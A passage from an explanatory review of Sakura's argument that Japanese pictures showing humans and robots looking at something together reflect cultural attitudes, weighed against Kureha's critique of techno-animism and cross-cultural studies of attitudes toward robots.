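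Sakura seems to have moved towards the first of these readings. In *Science, Technology and Society Team*, a 2022 summary of his team's work at RIKEN, he says the comparison with prints raised the possibility that people in Japan see robots as akin to infants. This reading fits his sources better, and it also fits Michio Okada's "weak robots", which he praises at the end of "Robot and ukiyo-e". Okada and his colleagues build robots with deliberate shortcomings, such as a rubbish bin that relies on children's help, and find that people communicate with them more easily than with powerful ones. Sakura suggests that the idea may come from a Japanese view of robots as "friends", but a robot that needs children's help seems more like a very young child than a friend.

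Sakura's account of the West has a similar difficulty. In the body of the article, he suggests that the facing pictures may reflect a view of robots as subordinate to people, "rather like pet animals". In the abstract, he writes that Western society has no code that fixes whether robots are superior or inferior to humans, which easily leads people to see them as a threat. These accounts conflict, because a pet clearly ranks below its owner. The two could be reconciled if Westerners want robots to be subordinate and fear that they won't stay that way, but Sakura doesn't argue this.

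Facing someone also doesn't imply that either of you is in charge. Friends talking across a table face each other, and so do chess players. Two soldiers on parade look the same way, even if one commands the other. A picture's composition can suggest a relationship, but we usually need to know what the people are doing to tell who outranks whom.

### Apes, nature and the fear of AI

Sakura reports a similar pattern in primatology, his old field. In photographs, Japanese primatologists are often looking at something together with gorillas and chimpanzees, while European and American researchers are more likely to be face to face with them. He suggests that people treat robots and apes similarly because both are "human-like but non-human". The data are preliminary and unpublished, and he gives no numbers. If the pattern is real, it also weakens his conclusion that this shared pose indicates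 similar rank, unless Japanese primatologists regard gorillas as their equals.

Sakura attributes the parallel to much the same contrast between Christian and East Asian views of nature that his RIKEN team started from. He recalls that the American zoologist Edward Morse was surprised to meet almost no opposition when he lectured on Darwin in Japan. Japanese primatologists likewise felt freer to describe monkeys in human terms, and discovered complex societies and the beginnings of culture among them.

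A sense of continuity with nature is a different explanation from the one Sakura set out to give, which was about how Japanese people relate to one another. If that sense makes robots acceptable, the mothers and children in the prints aren't needed to explain why. Both could matter, but his pictures can't separate their effects.

Sakura also connects the pictures with fears about AI. He mentions Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a "singularity", when AI overtakes human abilities around the middle of this century, and Nick Bostrom's argument that AI could cause human extinction. He writes that such ideas "do not seem to have had as much resonance in Japan", perhaps partly because people there see robots differently. He cites no evidence for this weaker resonance, and he allows that Western fear of robots could instead have produced the pictures in which humans and robots face each other. His claim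 is about how people respond to these warnings, not whether the warnings are correct.

Sakura also thinks Japan's cultural characteristics can help people coexist with AI and robots, and he writes in the RIKEN summary that they may contribute distinctively to the norms of such a society. He draws some support from a 2010 study by Lin Wang and colleagues, who found that people trust a robot more, and work with it better, when it follows their own culture's norms, for example by hinting instead of giving direct advice. This finding is a reason to design robots differently for different countries, but it doesn't show that Japanese norms would suit everyone.

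Sakura ends with four tasks for future research. He wants specialists to study how Japanese artists used perspective and how people viewed their pictures. He also wants scholars to examine animism more carefully, since he finds an existing attempt to link it with the shifting viewpoint in Japanese painting "hardly convincing". The third task is to re-examine the contrast with the West, because European thinkers such as Henri Bergson, Jakob von Uexküll and Maurice Merleau-Ponty also stressed how closely people are tied to their surroundings. The fourth is to compare Japan, Korea, Taiwan and China. He doesn't call for a better sample of Western paintings, or for an explanation of how a relationship between mother and infant becomes one between equals.

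## How has the argument been received, and does other evidence support it?

Sakura's article has had little scrutiny. Nobody seems to have repeated its image searches or published a direct rebuttal. The fullest discussion by other researchers seems to be one paragraph in a 2026 review of 95 papers on culture and social robots, which are robots designed to interact with people.

The reviewers get the outline right but overstate the result. They write that the shared gaze is entirely absent from the Western pictures, although Sakura counted 12 English examples in his first set and 7 in his second. They also trace the Japanese pictures to the animism of Shinto, Japan's native religion, and list the article under animistic and religious influences, although Sakura mainly explained the pictures by how Japanese people relate to one another. They don't mention any of the problems with how he collected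 and sorted the pictures.

Some related work doesn't cite Sakura. For example, Gray's (2026) Stanford master's thesis, *Living with Robots, Life with Robots*, covers much of the same ground in studying how Japanese engineers and robot owners are preparing for a life shared with robots. Most of the arguments and experiments below aren't replies to Sakura either, but they are relevant to his claims.

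### Kureha's critique of techno-animism

The nearest thing to a debate is about techno-animism, the attitude of treating machines as having something like a soul. The philosopher Makoto Kureha published a critique of the idea in 2021, after working in a robotics laboratory at Osaka University. In *日本人とロボット* ("Japanese people and robots"), a talk from March 2021, Kureha divides the case for techno-animism into three claims:

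- an observation, that Japanese people treat artefacts as animate and are friendlier to them than Westerners are
- an explanation, that this comes from traditional and especially religious views of nature
- an evaluation, that the Japanese attitude is a better basis for a society shared with machines

Kureha doubts all three. Kureha also corrects the common claim that Anne Allison coined the term in 2006. The anthropologist Takuji Okuno had used it in the title of a 1983 article.

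The observation combines two attitudes, treating objects as alive and feeling friendly towards them, and a person can have one without the other. Someone who shouts at a television with a bad picture is treating it as alive without being fond of it. People everywhere automatically see life in moving shapes and respond to computers as if they were people. Kureha accepts, though, that there is some evidence of a difference in explicit beliefs, with Japanese people more often saying that objects can have souls. By the time of a second talk, in December 2022, Kureha could point to two surveys. One, from 1999, asked people in Japan, Britain and Ireland whether living and non-living things have life or a spirit, and the Japanese more often said yes. The other, from 2020, found Japanese students more willing than American ones to say that a soul can dwell in an object. Kureha found no such support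 for the claim about friendliness.

This partial concession supports Sakura's argument a little, because people who can imagine a soul in an object may find it easier to imagine a robot sharing their attention. But the lack of evidence of friendliness toward robots weakens his starting assumption that Japan readily accepts them.

Kureha uses history to dispute techno-animism, whose supporters often say that the Japanese have always lived in harmony with nature and now extend the same feeling to machines. People in Japan cleared forests on a large scale long before industrialization, and according to the historian Conrad Totman, the forests recovered because the authorities restricted logging and planted trees, not because anyone loved nature. Memorial services for whales, which look like kindness to animals, came from awe and fear. In the 1999 survey, more than 70% of respondents, whatever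 their nationality or religion, agreed that humans, animals and plants are all fellows.

Most of "Robot and ukiyo-e" is unaffected by this criticism, because its central argument is about relationships between people and doesn't depend on how the Japanese have treated nature. The criticism does apply to the passage on apes, Darwin and East Asian views of nature, which relies on the contrast that Kureha attacks. The survey also suggests that thinking of other living things as "fellows" is common in Britain and Ireland.

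Kureha's objections to the evaluation apply most directly to Sakura, who also thinks that Japan's cultural characteristics can help people coexist with robots. Kureha asks what the benefit would be. One possible benefit is that people who see robots as alive won't abuse them. But Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues found that children who mistreated a robot did so out of curiosity or for fun, even though they saw it as human-like.

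Praise for a supposedly Japanese attitude to robots may also hide problems in how Japanese engineers design them. Kureha cites the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson, who found that Japanese roboticists tend to reproduce stereotypes about men's and women's roles. Robertson also discusses the city of Nanto, which in 2011 entered Paro, a robot seal, in a family register. Kureha takes this as a sign that Japan separates Japanese people from others, whereas Western countries separate humans from everything else. If that is right, a robot could join the seken, the web of people whose opinion matters, while foreign residents stayed outside it. Accepting robots as "fellows" in Sakura's sense would then be weaker evidence of openness than it seems.

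Kureha concludes only that treating robots as animate doesn't deserve praise. Kureha thinks the habit is usually harmless and sees no good evidence so far of serious psychological damage, though companies could exploit people's attachment to a robot by inventing needs for it and selling products to meet them.

### Sakura's own doubts

Sakura shares some of these worries. In the abstract of a November talk to a Science Council of Japan forum, *AI と安心感* ("AI and reassurance"), Sakura (2022) argues that how risky a technology feels depends mainly on how new and how frightening it is. A robot's looks and functions can make it more or less frightening, but AI always seems new, so people are likely to see it as risky whatever form it takes. Sakura suggests that techno-animism could reduce groundless anxiety, but he also calls the concept vague and warns that it easily becomes linked to Japanese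 nationalism.

If people feel calmer because a machine seems alive, their fears of real dangers may ease along with the "groundless" ones. Sakura's proposal would need some way to separate the two, and the abstract doesn't offer one.

Five weeks later his research project held an online symposium, "Rethinking Techno-animism", which about 150 people attended. Kureha was one of the speakers. The reference list for Kureha's talk doesn't include "Robot and ukiyo-e", so this critique wasn't aimed at the article either.

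The project's final report, Sakura (2023), in *AIとロボットの社会受容におけるテクノアニミズム概念の有効性の検討と国際比較*, describes the search for techno-animism elsewhere in East Asia. The team had planned fieldwork in South Korea and Taiwan, but the pandemic kept them out until October and November 2022, and they managed only short visits. What they found there was mixed:

- They learned of memorial services for dolls and animals, which they had thought of as Japanese, elsewhere in the region.
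- In Taiwan, they saw Buddhist figures redesigned as cute mascots, which might be related to techno-animism. A display at the Confucius temple in Taipei, on the other hand, stressed mathematics and reason.
- In South Korea, the animal characters of the messaging app KakaoTalk looked promising, but a professor of design told them that Korean product and character design has almost no animist tradition.
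- The feeling of being one with nature, which they had expected East Asian countries to share, seemed to differ somewhat between them.

Sakura acknowledges that these are impressions from a few interviews and visits. Still, they are evidence that some supposedly Japanese customs aren't confined to Japan and that East Asia isn't uniform enough to treat as one culture.

The project also surveyed the Japanese public. Many respondents said they see robots as something like living things, but many also said they don't feel the same way about robots and animals. The second finding fits poorly with the article, where Sakura suggested that people may relate to robots and apes in similar ways and that robots and pets are close in the Japanese imagination. The analysis was unfinished when he wrote the report, and he gave no percentages.

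### Do people in Japan like robots more?

Researchers have compared attitudes to robots across countries for about twenty years, and the results don't support the popular belief that Japanese people love robots. Sakura cites two of the best-known studies as evidence against this belief.

Christoph Bartneck and colleagues (2007) gave the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale questionnaire to people in China, Germany, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. Americans were the most positive and Mexicans the most negative, although the Mexican sample may have been too small to trust. The Japanese were less positive than expected. *Designing for culturally responsive social robots* notes that they were also significantly more worried about harm to society. Bartneck's team suggested that the Japanese had seen enough of robots to know their weaknesses. The team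 recruited some participants through an online community for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. These participants liked robots more than the others did, but owning an Aibo made no difference.

Kerstin Haring and colleagues (2014) compared university students in Japan and Europe and found that the two groups had similar attitudes to robots and a similar level of fear. Japanese students had seen more robots on television and in manga but had encountered fewer in real life.

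Early in his article, Sakura lists this second study among those reporting slightly more dislike of robots in Japan, whereas both Kureha and Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, describe the groups as about equal. Later he cites the study in support of his own view, because the Japanese students preferred humanoid robots to other kinds. These uses are compatible, since someone can be lukewarm about robots in general and still prefer the ones that look like people.

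The results also depend on how researchers measure attitudes. Karl MacDorman and colleagues (2009) compared Japanese and American university staff using a questionnaire and an implicit test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people link ideas. Kureha reports that the Japanese were more positive on the questionnaire but not on the implicit test. Yam and colleagues add that both groups preferred humans to robots, and that both associated robots with weapons, the Americans slightly more strongly. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern for Japanese and Dutch participants. The Japanese gave more favourable answers when asked directly, but there was no evidence of a difference on the implicit measure.

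One possible reason is that people in Japan have often heard that their country loves robots, and answer questionnaires accordingly. Implicit tests also have weaknesses, so they don't prove the questionnaires wrong. But Sakura's method assumes that pictures reveal unconscious attitudes, and these two studies found the least difference in those attitudes.

Attitudes can be even less favorable in practice. Prochaska-Meyer and Wagner (2022), in *Japan auf dem Weg zu einer Roboter-Gesellschaft* ("Japan on the way to a robot society"), report concerns among medical staff about care robots and a gap between what developers build and what care workers need.

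### Companions or tools?

Sakura's conclusion is about how people in Japan see a robot's place beside them, so surveys of how much people like robots can't settle it. Studies of the roles people give to robots are a better test, and several support his conclusion. Marlena Fraune and colleagues (2022) held workshops in the United States and Japan on designing robots to relieve loneliness in older people. The American group thought of the robot as a tool, while the Japanese group saw it as a companion.

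In games run by Jurgis Karpus and colleagues (2025), Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with other humans, while Japanese participants treated the two more alike. This is perhaps the best support for Sakura's idea of robots as "fellows", because the players had to act and not just give an opinion. The results don't show why they acted that way, or connect their behavior to mothers, children or a shared gaze.

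The evidence on comfort with humanlike robots is less consistent. Noah Castelo and Miklos Sarvary (2022) found that Americans grow less comfortable as robots become more humanlike. *A comparative psychological evaluation of a robotic avatar in Dubai and Japan* (2025) cites this pattern as absent among Japanese participants. But Hiroko Kamide and Tatsuo Arai (2017) found more unease about humanlike robots in Japan than in the United States. The studies used different robots and questions, so a preference for a particular robot could look like a cultural difference.

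Other results fit Sakura's theory badly. Gabriele Trovato and Friederike Eyssel (2017), whom he cites only in a list, showed Italian and Japanese teenagers an Asian-looking robot and a Western-looking one. The Japanese teenagers attributed more of a mind to the Western-looking robot, especially if they had animist leanings. The researchers explained this by saying that these teenagers attribute minds to things outside their own group, such as nature. Sakura, by contrast, argues that a robot that can share attention belongs to the group. If the researchers' explanation is right, people can credit a robot with a mind because it seems foreign.

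Nationality may also be the wrong thing to measure. Serena Marchesi and colleagues (2021) had people play a ball-passing game with a robot. Participants with more collectivist values, who put more weight on the group, passed the robot the ball more often, but nationality didn't predict how participants played. This partly fits Sakura's argument, since it connects how people treat robots with how they relate to one another. But it also implies that a collectivist Italian and a collectivist Japanese person might treat a robot the same way.

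The most relevant experiment, by Marchesi and colleagues (2023), took place outside Japan and tested how Singaporean and Italian participants responded to a robot face on a screen. The Singaporeans were more inclined to engage in joint attention with it, while the Italians found it more engaging when it made eye contact than when it didn't. This resembles the contrast in Sakura's pictures between looking at something together and looking at each other, and the evidence comes from people's responses instead of a photographer's choices.

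If this result holds up, it supports the link Sakura's theory draws between culture and gaze, but weakens the idea that the pattern is Japanese, because Singapore has no tradition of ukiyo-e and its people don't live in the Japanese seken. The comparison covers only Singapore and Italy, though, and they differ in many ways besides how their people relate to one another, including how often people encounter robots.

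### Other explanations

Yam and colleagues offer three other reasons why people in Asia might accept machines more readily: history, religion and exposure. They think early societies everywhere probably believed that spirits animate the natural world. Buddhism and Shinto continued to include such spirits, while Western thought increasingly set humans apart. To people who see humans as separate, a machine that does human work can seem like an outsider that threatens their jobs and their sense of being special.

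Some evidence supports a religious explanation. Ikari and colleagues (2023) asked people in Japan and the United States how much moral care robots deserve. People with more animist beliefs showed more concern for robots in Japan, and people who placed humans at the centre of things showed less in the United States. Sakura's theory doesn't predict either result, because it doesn't draw on beliefs about spirits. Both accounts could still be partly true, since belief in spirits might affect whether people care about a robot, and habits of relating to other people might affect how they sit beside it.

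Exposure includes stories and real encounters. Japanese children grow up with Astro Boy, a heroic android, and Doraemon, a robot cat who lives with a family and helps their son, while Hollywood produced *The Terminator*. The evidence on real encounters is mixed. Japanese students who had seen a real robot were less negative about robots than those who hadn't, but people can also learn from experience that robots break down and disappoint. Jeonghye Han and colleagues (2009) asked parents in South Korea, Japan and Spain about robots that teach children. The Spanish parents were the most negative, and the Korean parents were more open than the Japanese, perhaps because online learning was already common in South Korea. We would not expect the Korean parents to be more open than the Japanese if the explanation were something unique to Japan.

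Yam and colleagues admit that most of their proposed mechanisms are untested. Their account is no better established than Sakura's, although exposure is easier to study because experimenters can vary it.

A different explanation is that governments and companies have promoted the idea of a special Japanese bond with robots. Gray summarises three scholars who make similar arguments. Robertson shows how official and corporate messages shape what the public imagines. Selma Šabanović describes robotics researchers building a story of Japanese uniqueness to ground their own work, and Mateja Kovacic traces how corporate and government strategies produced a national "robot culture". Kureha agrees, and adds that the government, industry and universities promoted the idea to increase demand for robots.

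Promotion could have directly produced the pictures Sakura counted, which makes it a serious rival explanation. A company that wants to sell a robot as a companion has good reason to photograph it beside a person, looking the same way. Sakura's example photograph of a human and robot looking at a third item came from Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist famous for building an android copy of himself. If many of the Japanese pictures came from people who make or sell robots, the counts may reflect how the industry wants the public to see robots.

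One of Gray's examples shows that the pose can be deliberate. Since 2020 a volunteer project called Robot Friendly has given shops a blue sticker announcing that customers may bring their robots in. The sticker shows a girl with a shopping bag and a small robot side by side. The artist was making a case for letting robots in, whereas Sakura assumes that such compositions reveal what their makers unconsciously think.

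However, promotion and culture are hard to separate. Gray objects to only debunking roboticists' talk about culture, because roboticists also act on what they say, and the sticker does change where a robot can go. *The Ubuntu Robot* (2022) likewise credits Šabanović with finding a "relational" approach to robot design in Japan, as well as a story told about it. Advertisers tend to choose images they expect their audience to like. A campaign could succeed because it draws on an existing habit of looking at things together, or it could create the habit of picturing robots that way, and we can't tell which came first by counting the finished pictures.
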